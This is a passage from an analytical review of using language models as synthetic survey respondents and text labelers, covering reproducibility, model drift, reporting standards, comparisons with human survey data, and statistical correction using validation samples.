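By this measure, two-stage samples were almost exactly as repeatable as human ones. Yet average agreement with the human answers stayed below 0.50 in nearly all the synthetic conditions, and the more elaborate methods improved it much less than they improved consistency. Demographics and broad preferences were fairly stable between waves. Perceptions of products, multi-question scales and relationships between variables were much less stable, and market researchers often care most about these.

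The study covers one topic, and three weeks is too short to show what happens when a developer replaces a model. People on Prolific are also not a random sample of the population, so the synthetic samples could differ from them without differing as much from the public. But that is a weak reason to rely on the synthetic samples, since nothing in the study suggests that they were closer to the public than the panel was.

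Repeating a synthetic study cannot reveal its distance from the truth. Let Q₁ and Q₂ be the model's distributions in two waves, and b₁ and b₂ the estimates from them. Then

b₂ − b₁ = [β(Q₂) − β(Q₁)] + (e₂ − e₁),

where e₁ and e₂ are the sampling errors. The first term is the change in the model. The real value β(P) does not appear anywhere in the equation.

Drift also affects researchers who have real measurements. Suppose they use a validation sample in March to estimate how often a model mislabels texts, then have it label the remaining texts in June. If the developer changed the model in between, the March error rate may not apply to the June labels. It is safer to submit the validation texts and the others together, in random order, and to repeat the validation whenever the version changes.

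### Open-weight and closed models

Researchers can store an open-weight model and run the same version for as long as they have suitable software and hardware. Nobody can update it without their knowledge, add hidden instructions or withdraw it. Fixing the random seed makes the draws repeatable too, apart from small numerical differences between machines.

These advantages depend on keeping a copy of the model. Many researchers instead use open-weight models through an online host, which can change its software or switch to a compressed version that needs less memory. They then face some of the same problems as with a closed model, although they can still download the original and check whether it gives the same results. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera put the cost of renting a suitable processor at only $0.50 to $1.50 an hour for the models they tested.

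Researchers can rerun a stored open-weight model to confirm that it produced the published output. The rerun does not show whether the model was trained on the test cases, and few developers of these models disclose the training data.

The best closed models may also be more accurate, and a researcher shouldn't accept much larger errors just to make a study repeatable. How much less accurate an open model is depends on the task. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera find that models with at least 70 billion parameters often classify political texts no better than models with 20 to 40 billion. They report that in many such tasks the best results still come from RoBERTa, a small, older model that researchers train on their own labelled examples. RoBERTa picks the highest-scoring category instead of drawing tokens at random, so a trained copy gives the same label each time. But it can't be used without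 labelled examples, and it can't simulate a survey respondent.

Researchers can often use both kinds of model, running the main analysis on the most accurate closed model and repeating it on a stored open one. If the conclusions agree, others can check at least one version of the study after the closed model is no longer available. The conclusions could still be wrong, because models trained on similar text can make the same mistakes.

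### What to record

*Curation and Reproducibility in an Artificial Intelligence World* treats closed models as a familiar problem, comparing them with the licensed software and online systems that economists already use. Economists mostly use online services to obtain or code data, and they can preserve the output as an ordinary dataset. Others can then check every later step of the analysis without access to the service.

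A human survey cannot be repeated exactly either. Nobody can interview the same people again in the same week, so researchers archive the answers. But another pollster can draw a new sample from the same population, which is impossible with a model that no longer exists. Researchers who use a model therefore need to keep a fuller record.

| What to record | Why others need it |
|---|---|
| Exact model version, not a name such as "latest" | To run the same model or learn that it is gone |
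| Date and time of each request | To look for updates and daily rhythms |
| Full text of every prompt, including rejected ones and any system prompt | To see how much searching came before the result |
| Temperature, other settings and software | To draw from the same distribution |
| All raw output, including refusals and invalid answers | To check the later steps without the model |
| Number of runs and the spread of their results | To judge whether a new result differs by more than chance |
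| For an open-weight model, a stored copy or a link to the exact file | To rerun the study years later |

Most of these items are also on Timoneda and Vallejo Vera's list for language models, which includes the exact version, prompt, settings, software and date of access. Rejected prompts are the hardest item to obtain. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera observe that researchers are not expected to report every prompt they tried and are not used to doing so. An automatic log of all requests would help, but readers would still have to trust the researcher to publish all of it.

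### Rules of journals and professional bodies

Leading journals in economics and political science commonly require authors to deposit their data and code. When the deposit includes the model's raw output, readers can rerun the statistical analysis. Standards for the steps before that analysis are less settled. BYU's *SPSA 2026* (2026), the notice for a January 2026 roundtable of political scientists, states that researchers still lack a set of best practices for validating and justifying their use of generative AI.

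*A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science*, by Feuerriegel, Barrie, Spirling and colleagues, offers a common format for reporting such studies. On the form, *GUIDE-LLM*, researchers give brief, specific information about how they used a model, and they complete separate sections if they used several models for different purposes. They may write "N/A" or refer to an appendix. A checklist like this makes omissions easier to notice, but researchers have to complete it only if a journal requires it.

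Survey organisations have concentrated on keeping synthetic answers separate from human ones. The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the main professional body for American pollsters, revised its rules in June 2026. Its *Code of Ethics* (2026) defines respondents as human beings and treats "silicon responses, digital twins, synthetic responses" separately. In its *Call for Comments* on the proposed changes, AAPOR explained that words such as "poll" and "survey" refer to data from people, and that researchers must clearly identify synthetic data. Under that definition, a firm could not describe 1,000 model answers as a survey of 1,000 Americans.

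Before the vote, AAPOR (2026) told members that the revision would also add or expand some disclosure requirements, and that the association would no longer review the code on a fixed five-year cycle. A task force has published more detailed advice in *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research* (Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues, 2026), along with a disclosure tool.

AAPOR has long expected pollsters to publish their question wording and interview dates. The closest equivalents for a silicon sample are the full prompt and the dates of the requests. But pollsters do not normally publish discarded drafts of a question, so a researcher who follows polling custom would leave out the rejected prompts.

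ESOMAR, an international association of market researchers, shares a code with the International Chamber of Commerce. The 2025 revision added definitions and responsibilities for AI, synthetic data and synthetic personas, and emphasized transparency and human oversight, according to Journal of Cyber Policy's *ESOMAR announces major update to the ICC/ESOMAR International Code*. The code describes itself as a set of fundamental principles for self-regulation, and has articles on transparency and publishing findings. Such principles can oblige a firm to be open with a client about synthetic data. A client who wants to be able to repeat the study should also write the model version, prompts and raw output into the contract.

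## How synthetic answers compare with human answers

To check whether a simulation's output resembles what people say, researchers need human answers to the same questions, because repeating the simulation only shows whether its output is stable. They have now made this comparison many times, and the results depend on what they compare. A model can come close to the public's average answer while getting many individuals' answers wrong. It can also predict which of two messages persuades more people while misjudging how many agree with either.

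*Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith et al., September 2026), a report by the Pew Research Center, a nonprofit American polling organisation, compared synthetic surveys with high-quality polls. The surveys used digital twins, synthetic respondents modelled on particular real people. The twins estimated public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. Synthetic respondents also tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and to make some answers look nearly universal, according to the report's chapter *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*.

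Pew Research Center isn't neutral about the wider question. In a May 2026 Q&A, its staff described asking real people for their views as a core principle of polling, so a better result might not have changed how Pew works. But Pew published its prompts and the list of facts in each profile, so others can check the test. In an article quoted in Bessette Pitney Text's *Why Polling Is Difficult This year* (2026), Pew's president, Michael Dimock, warned that synthetic polls were multiplying before the November midterm elections.

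### Averages

Early results were encouraging. In a 2023 study, Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-3 first-person descriptions of participants in the American National Election Studies, including their party and ideology, and had it predict their votes. For 2012, the simulated Republican share was 39%, compared with 40% among the real participants. The figures were 43% and 48% for 2016, and 47% and 41% for 2020. The error was largest for 2020, an election held after GPT-3's training data ended. The predictions matched individual votes well in all three years, but an American's party is usually enough to predict their vote.

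Researchers at Harvard's Ash Center found that GPT-3.5's answers were fairly close to those of human panels on topics such as support for abortion and approval of the Supreme Court.

The polling firm Verasight has since tested synthetic answers to American survey questions. It sells surveys of real people, so it benefits when synthetic ones do badly. Morris's *Synthetic Sampling Report* found average errors between 4 and 23 percentage points, depending on the model. For comparison, a random sample of 100 adults is off by about 4 points on average when opinion is evenly divided. Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* reports errors of about 2 points for familiar questions and up to 12.8 points for newer ones. On a question about loosening local zoning rules to let builders add homes, the model got the most common answer wrong.

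The error on familiar questions may be small partly because their published answers were in the model's training data. Errors on newer questions matter more to researchers, who have little need to simulate a question that pollsters ask every week.

In *Synthetic Sampling Report II*, Morris, Leff and Enns compared synthetic answers with those of 1,500 adults. They switched to a newer model, GPT-5 with step-by-step reasoning, and used fuller descriptions of each person, adding their voting record and a question about attitudes. These changes did not reliably improve accuracy.

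Elections can test synthetic answers without leakage if the simulation is run before the vote. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* reports that synthetic data missed the margin between the two parties by 8.3 points across 14 races, while polling averages from the same day missed it by 6.4 (both are root mean squared errors, which give large misses extra weight). Fourteen races are too few to establish how much worse the synthetic polls are, especially since polls in different states often err in the same direction in a given year.

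Nearly all of this evidence is American. *Synthetic Participants in Behavioural Scientific Research*, a student dissertation at the London School of Economics, describes a comparison of three models, from OpenAI, Mistral and Anthropic, with 600 people in the United States and Egypt. The models reproduced the overall pattern of approval but matched the Egyptian answers considerably less well than the American ones.

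### Spread and relationships between answers

Synthetic answers can match the average of human answers without matching their distribution. If half the public rates a party at 20 out of 100 and half at 80, a synthetic sample in which everyone answers 50 has the right average, even though no member of the public gave that rating. *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data*, by Bisbee and colleagues, is the best-known demonstration of this problem. They had ChatGPT rate political and social groups while playing participants in the 2016 and 2020 election studies. The average ratings were close to the real ones, but the ratings varied less than the human ratings did, and regression coefficients often differed significantly from those in the human data.

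Later tests also found that models understate disagreement. Pew's staff had described this as a common finding before their September study. On the zoning question, Verasight's synthetic sample contained almost no "don't know" answers, so both positions looked more popular than they were. A lack of variation also makes the usual standard errors too small.

For *Plausible but Not Valid*, Mantas Lukauskas and Viktorija Šarkauskaitė gave 37 models profiles of Lithuanian employees, had them complete a 68-item questionnaire about work and organisational change, and compared their answers with those of 263 real employees. Within one questionnaire, a real employee's answers had a standard deviation of 1.19 points, compared with 0.79 for a synthetic respondent's. A simple classifier could tell real and synthetic questionnaires apart almost perfectly.

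The synthetic answers were also too coherent. Psychologists often look for indirect effects, such as a positive attitude to change raising engagement, which in turn improves performance. The models' data contained significant indirect effects on four of seven paths where the human data showed none. The human sample of 263 may have missed weak effects, so some of the four may be real. A prediction test gave stronger evidence of a difference. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė trained a regression on synthetic respondents and used it to predict real people's answers. It did worse than guessing the average for everyone, with an R² of −0.14, whereas a regression trained on real respondents scored 0.28. Telling the models to avoid bias, or showing them examples of complete human answers, did not close the gap.

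How researchers ask for an answer matters a good deal. Benjamin Maier and colleagues, from the consultancy PyMC Labs and the consumer-goods company Colgate-Palmolive, noticed that models asked for a rating from 1 to 5 choose the middle values far too often. In *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings* (2025), they instead had the model write a free-text answer about how likely a consumer was to buy a product. Software then compared this text with five reference statements, one for each point on the scale, and turned the similarities into a probability for each rating.

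They tested the method on 57 surveys about personal-care products, with 9,300 human answers. The method's distributions were much closer to the human ones than those from direct ratings. It scored above 0.85 on a similarity measure equal to 1 minus the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. Some of the missing variation therefore results from asking for a number, and researchers can recover it without training the model on consumers' answers. But they have to write the reference statements, and different statements would give different distributions, so the method has to be checked again when the type of question changes.

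### Differences between groups

Researchers often want a synthetic sample because it can include as many members of a small group as they like, but errors tend to be largest for these groups. *Synthetic Sampling Report IV* (Morris and Leff, 2026) summarizes Verasight's earlier work, reporting an error within 4 points for the whole population on common political questions, but an average of about 10 points for subgroups and as much as 30. For Black and Hispanic respondents, Verasight reports an average error of roughly 15 points.

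Some of that difference is sampling error in the human survey. If 180 of 1,500 respondents are Black, their answers will differ from those of all Black adults by about 3 points on average when opinion is evenly divided. For a group of 20, the average difference is about 9 points. An error of 30 points for a tiny group may therefore come as much from the survey as from the model, but sampling alone cannot produce an average error of 15 points for groups the size of these two.

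In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) measured how strongly demographics determine survey answers. They tested two Claude and two Llama models on ten questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American study, and 16 from the World Values Survey, which covers 63 countries. For each question, they calculated how much of the variation in answers lies between groups. Political views accounted for about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67% of the variation in the models' answers.

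Chen and colleagues took the human figures from the full surveys but had the models simulate only about 100 people per question. In a sample that small, dividing people at random into seven groups would appear to explain about 6% of the variation. Chance could therefore explain small excesses, but not 67%. The larger models exaggerated group differences at least as much as the smallest. In a simulated marketing task, the models inflated the gaps between groups two- to fourfold and would have led a firm to target the wrong group in 50% to 72% of cases.

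*When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, 2026) covers more topics and finds a less uniform pattern. It compares three leading models with ten surveys from the United States and Canada, on subjects from health and crime to technology. The models overstated group differences on some topics and understated them on others, and they seldom identified which groups differed most. They were less accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities.

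Ratto also found that the models' answers for each group were less accurate than giving every group the survey's overall average. This sounds damning, but the comparison favours the average. The model's error for group g is

(A_Q − A_P) + (d_Q − d_P),

where A is the overall average, d is the group's difference from it, and the subscripts stand for the model's output (Q) and the real population (P). Using the survey's average removes the first term entirely, and somebody had to run the survey to obtain it. A model with perfect group differences could still lose this contest because its overall average was wrong.

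### Flattened or exaggerated

Researchers disagree about whether models flatten groups or exaggerate the differences between them, partly because they define "flattening" differently. Some mean that a model makes all members of a group alike, and others mean that it makes different groups alike. A model that gives every Republican one answer and every Democrat another flattens groups only in the first sense.

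The choice of measure can also reverse the conclusion. Suppose two equally large groups differ by 10 points on a 100-point scale, with a standard deviation of 25 within each. Group membership then explains about 4% of the variation. If the model narrows the gap to 8 points but also shrinks the standard deviation to 8, membership explains 20%. A researcher comparing averages will conclude that the model flattens the difference, while one using the share of variation, as Chen and colleagues did, will conclude that it exaggerates the difference fivefold. In their marketing task, however, the gaps themselves were too wide, so the choice of measure does not fully explain the exaggeration.

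Another possible cause is that models give the most likely answer too often. A low temperature has this effect, and tuning may too. At a temperature of 0.5, for instance, the software squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to 100%. If a model had the right share for each group before this step, the results would be as follows.

| Real support in two groups | Real gap | Support after sharpening | Gap after sharpening |
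|---|---|---|---|
| 60% and 40% | 20 points | 69% and 31% | 38 points |
| 90% and 80% | 10 points | 99% and 94% | 5 points |

The same process nearly doubles the gap where the groups have opposite majorities and halves it where they share one. This would produce both the exaggerated differences and the nearly universal answers that Pew found. It would also help explain why the direction of the distortion depends on the topic in Ratto's study, since groups are more likely to have opposite majorities on party politics than on, say, whether education matters. But it cannot account for Ratto's finding that different models sometimes distort the same group in different ways on the same question, or for Verasight's observation that a model pulled party groups towards an even split.

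Some of the flattening probably occurs because the questions are new. A model can learn from plenty of text how Republicans and Democrats differ on immigration, but it has much less text about a new zoning proposal, so it may give both parties similar answers. Ratto found that models erased group differences in reports of access to services and other lived experience, which people perhaps discuss less often in terms of their group. Models can also get group differences wrong on familiar questions. The General Social Survey's questions are well known, yet Chen and colleagues found that models exaggerated the differences on almost all of those they tested.

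Prompt detail is a weaker explanation. Chen and colleagues found exaggeration when they gave the models little beyond demographics, but Pew also found it with digital twins, which have much fuller profiles. Garzón and colleagues, however, found that longer descriptions reduced clustering around the average. In the London dissertation, detail had little effect, while the choice of model mattered considerably. These studies also differ in their questions, models and measures, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of detail. A researcher could isolate it by giving the same models short and long profiles, testing both on old and new questions, and reporting the raw gaps and the spread within groups.

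### Individual answers

Digital twins should do best at predicting individuals, since each one draws on a real person's data. Olivier Toubia and co-authors tested this in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025). They created each twin by giving a model one American panel member's earlier answers to more than 500 questions. They then ran 19 preregistered studies and compared people with their twins on 164 outcomes, such as attitudes to hiring algorithms and willingness to share misinformation.

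The average correlation between a person's answer and their twin's was 0.20, so a straight-line prediction from the twin's answer would typically explain only about 4% of the variation in people's answers. The twins were only modestly more accurate than the same model given no information about the person. Toubia and co-authors describe five distortions: the twins relied on stereotypes, differed too little from one another, represented some kinds of people better than others, had ideological biases, and behaved more rationally than the people they simulated.

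People also answer inconsistently, which limits how well any method can predict a single answer. If two answers from the same person correlate at 0.7, even a perfect measure of their lasting opinion would correlate with one answer at √0.7, or about 0.84, which is still far above 0.20.

A simple statistical method can predict survey answers as well as a language model prompted with a demographic persona. Chen and colleagues built a lookup table that returns the most common answer among real people with the same demographics. On the American questions, the best language models only matched the table. On the World Values Survey, every model was 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate than the table. Giving partial credit for near misses did not change the result. Chen and colleagues tested only demographic prompts and make no claim about models with richer profiles or further training.

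Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė used richer profiles and got much the same result. They scored synthetic samples from 0 to 1 on a combination of six aspects of quality, including the distributions of answers and the relationships between them. The best of 37 models scored 0.81. A Gaussian copula, a statistical method that generates artificial answers with the same distributions and correlations as a real sample, scored 0.82. The copula had an advantage because it directly fits some of the properties that the score measures.

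Both baselines also need real answers to the same questions, although not from the same people, so they show that a language model adds little when a researcher already has a survey. No lookup table exists for an entirely new question, so a model that was only as accurate as a lookup table would be useful there. But models tend to be least accurate on new questions.

### Scores relative to human consistency

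Some of the most favourable figures compare a model's accuracy with people's own consistency. For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Joon Sung Park and colleagues (2024) interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each, then had a model simulate each person from the transcript. In a widely quoted result, the simulations matched the participants' answers to the General Social Survey 85% as accurately as the participants reproduced them two weeks later.

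The 85% is the simulations' accuracy divided by the participants' own consistency. Participants matched 81% of their earlier answers, and the simulations matched 69%, so nearly a third of the simulated answers were wrong. Simulations based on a few demographic facts scored 71% on the same scale. The interviews improved the score by 14 points, but most of the 85% did not depend on them.

Guessing also inflates such ratios. Toubia and co-authors published the panel data behind their twins in an earlier paper, *Twin-2K-500* (2025). There, the twins were right on about 72% of questions and people repeated their own answers on about 82%, a ratio of 88%. Random guessing would have scored about 59%, because many questions had only two options or gave credit for near misses. Let a be the accuracy of the twins, h that of people repeating their answers, and c that of guessing. A score that starts from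 zero for guessing is

(a − c)/(h − c) = (72 − 59)/(82 − 59) ≈ 57%.

On this scale, the twins covered a little over half of the distance between guessing and a person's own consistency.

The Colgate study reports a similar ratio, but for correlations across products. Maier and colleagues repeatedly split the human respondents in two and correlated the two halves' average product ratings. The synthetic ratings' correlation with the human ratings was 90% as high. This is impressive for a method with no training on the surveys, and a firm choosing which of 57 ideas to develop mainly needs their order. But the ratio doesn't measure how accurate the predicted ratings were, because a model that rated every product one point too high would get the same correlation. A high ratio is also easier to achieve when the products are hard to tell apart. If the two human halves correlate at 0.5, a model can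 score 90% with a correlation of 0.45, which explains about a fifth of the variation between products.

### Treatment effects

The best evidence for simulated respondents comes from experiments. For *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (2024), Luke Hewitt, Ashwini Ashokkumar, Isaias Ghezae and Robb Willer collected 70 preregistered survey experiments with nationally representative American samples, which contained 476 treatment effects and more than 105,000 participants. For each experiment, they had GPT-4 simulate the answers of people with varied demographic profiles who saw one of the treatments. They then averaged the answers for each condition and compared the averages.

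GPT-4's predicted effects correlated with the real ones at 0.85, and it did at least as well as human forecasters. Leakage is unlikely to explain this, because the correlation was 0.90 for studies still unpublished when GPT-4's training data ended. The experiments covered many topics and came from an archive, so the researchers could not pick famous results that a model would reproduce easily.

Treatment effects may be easier to predict than opinions because comparing conditions cancels the errors they share. If the model overstates support for a policy by 10 points whether or not people read a message, the estimated effect of the message is still correct. Differences between demographic groups are also comparisons, but to estimate them the researcher changes the description of the person, which can lead the model to produce a stereotype. In a survey experiment, the researcher changes the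 message and keeps the mix of people the same.

GPT-4 tended to predict effects that were too large, which can happen even when the correlation is high. If every prediction were twice the true effect, the correlation would still be 1. A researcher who used those predictions to plan an experiment would recruit only a quarter of the participants needed, because the required number is inversely proportional to the square of the effect. GPT-4 was also less accurate in a second collection of very large studies that each tested many treatments for the same outcome. Comparing the effects of 20 ways to encourage vaccination is harder than predicting which of many unrelated experiments had large effects.

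The result may not extend to experiments that depend on unstated circumstances. A survey experiment usually puts the whole treatment in the text, so a prompt can reproduce it almost exactly. In Gui and Toubia's pricing experiment, by contrast, the model's assumptions about unstated circumstances changed along with the price.

### New games and Horton's case for simulation

In *General Social Agents*, Benjamin Manning and John Horton (2025) went beyond existing experiments. They started with human choices in a few games related to the 11–20 request game. GPT-4 by itself had asked for 19 every time in the 11–20 game. They wrote instructions for simulated players based on theories of strategic thinking, such as how many steps ahead a player reasons, and used the human choices to select a mixture of these players. Then they tested the mixture on different games without adjusting it further.

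To make sure the games were new, the researchers defined a population of 883,320 games and drew 1,500 at random for human participants to play. In a preregistered test, the simulated players predicted people's first choices better on average than standard game theory, a leading behavioural model and the same language model without the instructions. This is strong evidence that a model can apply what it gained from one set of human choices to new games. However, the games all belong to one family with clear rules and a limited set of moves, so they are much simpler than opinions about public policy. The method also needed human data at the start.

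*Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (Horton, 2023) makes a broader case for using language models the way economists have long used *homo economicus*, an imaginary person who maximises his own benefit. Economists know that nobody is quite like this, but they put him in different situations to see what a theory implies. Similarly, a researcher can give a simulated person some money, information and preferences, vary the situation, and look for patterns worth testing on people. This use does not require a synthetic sample to stand in for a population.

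One of Horton's examples is a survey question from 1986 about a shop that raises the price of snow shovels after a storm. He varied the new price, the wording and the simulated person's politics. Running all these versions with people would take time and money, but simulating them takes minutes. The simulation can show which wording is confusing and where a change in price might start to matter, and the researcher can then spend the budget on testing those versions with people.

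This use tolerates errors that would ruin an opinion poll, because the final test is done with people. Its main weakness is that nobody can trace a language model's choice back to an assumption, as an economist can with *homo economicus*. The model may be repeating a textbook, so a simulation that agrees with a theory only weakly supports it. Horton recognises this problem and favours confirming interesting results with real subjects.

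Even when researchers use a simulation only to choose which ideas to test on people, they can miss correct ideas. Suppose that 10 of 100 ideas are right, and that a simulation supports 70% of the right ones and 20% of the wrong ones. A researcher who tests only the supported ideas will test 25 instead of 100, and 7 will succeed. The success rate rises from 10% to 28%, but the researcher never tests the other three correct ideas. Those are likely to be cases where people behave differently from what the model's training text would suggest, and they may be the discoveries social scientists most want to make.

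## Correcting errors with a sample of real data

A researcher can correct an estimate based on a model's output by using real measurements for a small random sample of the cases. Collecting this validation sample costs far less than measuring every case. The correction depends more on which cases the model gets wrong than on how many.

### Why high accuracy is not enough

Suppose a political scientist asks whether Democrats in Congress sponsor more health bills than Republicans. The true shares are 25% of Democratic bills and 20% of Republican bills, a gap of 5 points. A language model labels every Republican bill correctly but wrongly labels another 5 of every 100 Democratic bills as health bills. If each party sponsors half the bills, 97.5% of the labels are correct, but the gap estimated from them is 10 points, twice its true size.

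A much less accurate model could estimate the gap between the parties better. If it misses 10 health bills in every 100 bills from each party and wrongly labels 10 others as health bills, it is right only 80% of the time. But the errors cancel out within each party, so its estimate of the gap is correct.

To put this generally, let y be the real measurement (1 for a health bill, 0 for any other), ŷ the model's label and e = ŷ − y the error. Let x be 1 for a Democratic sponsor and 0 for a Republican. A regression of ŷ on x has the slope Cov(ŷ, x)/Var(x), and because ŷ = y + e,

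Cov(ŷ, x)/Var(x) = Cov(y, x)/Var(x) + Cov(e, x)/Var(x).

The plug-in coefficient therefore equals the true coefficient plus the coefficient from regressing the error on x. Ludwig and colleagues state this result for any number of covariates and trace it to 1990s work on survey errors.

Errors can cause bias even if the model's error rates are the same for both parties. Suppose it mislabels 10% of health bills and 10% of other bills, whichever party sponsors them. It then gives the health label to 30% of Democratic bills and 26% of Republican ones, so the gap shrinks from 5 points to 4. The average error still differs by party because a smaller share of Republican bills are about health, so a larger share can wrongly receive the label and a smaller share can wrongly lose it.

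An accuracy score puts only a loose limit on the possible bias. If 5% of all labels are wrong and every error adds a Democratic bill to the health category, 10% of Democratic bills are mislabeled and the estimated gap is 10 points too large. Ludwig and colleagues prove a general version of this point, so they accept uncorrected labels only from a model that makes no errors.

### Labels as an explanatory variable

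Researchers also use labels to explain something else, for example when they ask whether share prices rise after positive news. Let z be the share's return and y the true tone of a headline, and write z = αy + ν, leaving out the constant. Here ν is the part of the return that is unrelated to tone. A regression of z on the model's label ŷ gives

α × Cov(y, ŷ)/Var(ŷ) + Cov(ν, ŷ)/Var(ŷ).

The first ratio is usually below 1, which pulls the estimate towards zero. If half the headlines are positive and the model labels 90% of each kind correctly, the ratio is 0.8, and a true effect of 1 percentage point is estimated as 0.8 percentage points.

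The second ratio is zero if the labels are unrelated to the rest of the return. But a model whose training data included the share price's reaction may label the headline to match it, which would make the estimated effect too large. Researchers therefore cannot assume that label errors only weaken a relationship.

### Subtracting the error

When the label is the outcome, the correction follows directly from the formula. The researcher picks some bills at random, has experts label them and calculates e for each one. A regression of e on x in this validation sample estimates the bias, and the researcher subtracts it:

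corrected coefficient = plug-in coefficient − coefficient of the error on x.

In the health example, the gap between the parties is 10 percentage points based on the model's labels. In the validation sample, the share of Democratic bills labeled as health is 5 points higher for the model than for the experts, and the share of Republican bills is the same for both. Subtracting this 5-point error from the gap gives a corrected estimate of 5 points.

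The confidence interval has to allow for uncertainty in both numbers. Suppose the model labels 5,000 bills and the experts check another 250, and each party sponsored half the bills in each sample. If the shares in the samples exactly match the true shares, the results are as follows.

| Data used | Gap | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's labels only | 10 points | 1.2 points | 7.6 to 12.4 |
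| Experts' 250 labels only | 5 points | 5.3 points | −5.3 to 15.3 |
| Both, with the correction | 5 points | 2.3 points | 0.5 to 9.5 |

The plug-in interval is narrow but does not contain the true gap. The experts' labels alone are too few to show that a gap exists. The corrected interval contains the true gap and is less than half as wide as the one from the experts' labels alone. It is narrower because the experts' labels are needed only to estimate the model's errors, which vary much less from bill to bill than the topics do.

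Ludwig and colleagues suggest calculating the interval with the bootstrap, in which the researcher repeatedly resamples both sets of bills and recomputes the corrected coefficient.

When the label is an explanatory variable, subtracting a single coefficient is not enough, because the errors affect both the covariance and the variance in the regression formula. Ludwig and colleagues use the validation sample to estimate and remove the distortion in each, then divide the corrected covariance by the corrected variance.

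### When the correction beats real data alone

Statisticians have developed this idea into general methods. Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced prediction-powered inference in 2023, and Egami and colleagues proposed design-based supervised learning for social scientists the same year. *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* (Simeone and Romano, 2025) reviews prediction-powered inference for fields such as robotics and healthcare, where real data are scarce.

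Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2026), in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, write both methods as one formula. Suppose the researcher has n cases with a real measurement and N others with only the model's output. The estimate of an average is

w × (average of ŷ over the N cases) + (average of y − w × ŷ over the n cases),

where w is a weight between 0 and 1. At w = 0 the formula ignores the model. At w = 1 it makes the full correction, as in the health example, and Krsteski and colleagues treat design-based supervised learning as this case. A later version of prediction-powered inference uses the validation sample to choose the w that gives the smallest variance. For any fixed w, the model's average error drops out, because ŷ enters once with a plus sign and once with a minus.

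Whether the model helps is then a matter of variance. The corrected estimate is more precise than the real data alone if

w² Var(ŷ)/N + Var(y − wŷ)/n < Var(y)/n.

The first term is close to zero when N is large, and running the model on more cases costs little. If the model's answers get full weight, the combined estimate is then more precise than the real sample alone only if the model's errors vary less than the real measurements. When the model's answers vary as much as people's, that means the correlation ρ between the model's answers and people's must be above 0.5. With the best weight, the variance falls to (1 − ρ²)Var(y)/n, so n real cases give the same precision as n/(1 − ρ²) real cases would without the model.

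| Correlation between model output and real measurement | What 100 real cases are worth |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 104 |
| 0.5 | 133 |
| 0.8 | 278 |
| 0.9 | 526 |

Model labels for texts are often accurate enough to be very useful. If half the texts belong to a category and the model labels 90% of each kind correctly, the correlation between its labels and the correct ones is 0.8. Simulated individuals are much less useful. The answers of the digital twins that Toubia and co-authors tested had an average correlation of 0.20 with the real people's answers. At that correlation, adding twins to a survey of 1,000 people improves its precision about as much as interviewing 42 more people.

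Design-based supervised learning also works when some cases were more likely than others to enter the validation sample. It divides each error by the case's probability of selection, so an error on a bill with a 5% chance of selection counts 20 times. A researcher can therefore oversample a small group and still get a valid estimate for the whole dataset.

### A test on Congressional bills

Ludwig and colleagues tested the correction on 10,000 Congressional bills that human annotators had already labeled by topic. The Congressional Bills Project had trained these annotators for a full academic quarter, and the test treats their labels as the truth. For each trial, the researchers drew 5,000 bills at random, ran a regression on the model's labels, and then corrected it with the human labels for 250 of those bills. They ran 1,000 trials for every combination of topic, covariate, model and prompt,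 and counted how often the 95% interval contained the coefficient estimated from all 10,000 human labels.

The table gives the coverage for a typical combination (the median) and for a bad one (the 5th percentile).

| Model | Plug-in: typical | Plug-in: bad | Corrected: typical | Corrected: bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 82.0% | 38.1% | 93.0% | 91.0% |
| GPT-4o | 92.0% | 63.7% | 92.7% | 90.2% |
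| GPT-5-mini | 90.6% | 58.9% | 92.7% | 90.3% |
| GPT-5-nano | 77.9% | 38.7% | 93.0% | 90.6% |

With GPT-4o, plug-in intervals were nearly as reliable as corrected ones in a typical regression. But in one regression out of 20, the plug-in intervals covered the true value 64% of the time or less, and a researcher without human labels could not tell whether theirs was one of these. The corrected intervals covered the true value slightly less than 95% of the time with every model.

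The correction also removed almost all the bias. For GPT-4o, the middle 90% of plug-in biases ranged from −1.4 to 1.5 standard deviations of the estimate before the correction and from −0.06 to 0.05 after it. Labelling more bills would have narrowed the plug-in estimates' intervals without reducing their bias, just as adding synthetic respondents does.

In every combination, the corrected estimates with 250 validated bills were closer on average to the true coefficients than estimates from the 250 human labels alone. The advantage was still noticeable at 500 bills but had mostly disappeared at 1,250. The size of these gains may not carry over to other texts. The models may have seen the project's public labels in training, so they could be less accurate on a new collection. In that case the correction would still be valid, but less precise.

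### Corrected survey simulations

Krsteski and colleagues applied the correction to simulated people, using two American surveys. In the National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES), about 8,500 people twice listed what they had eaten over the previous 24 hours. The estimand was their average energy intake, 1,766 kilocalories a day. The researchers also used answers from the American Trends Panel, which Pew recruits randomly: 691 about living standards compared with one's parents, and 643 about whether Supreme Court justices keep their politics out of major cases.

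Krsteski and colleagues simulated the answers in four ways, using GPT-4o mini and three small open-weight models. Two methods used prompts. One prompt gave only a person's demographics, and the other added a persona that a second model had written from the person's earlier answers. The other two methods fine-tuned the model, either on earlier answers to the same survey or on a large collection of other opinion questions. The researchers then corrected each average with 100 human answers. The table shows the error as a percentage of the true average, averaged over the three questions.

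| Source of the simulated answers | No correction | Full weight (w = 1) | Best weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographics in the prompt | 55.6% | 11.2% | 4.3% |
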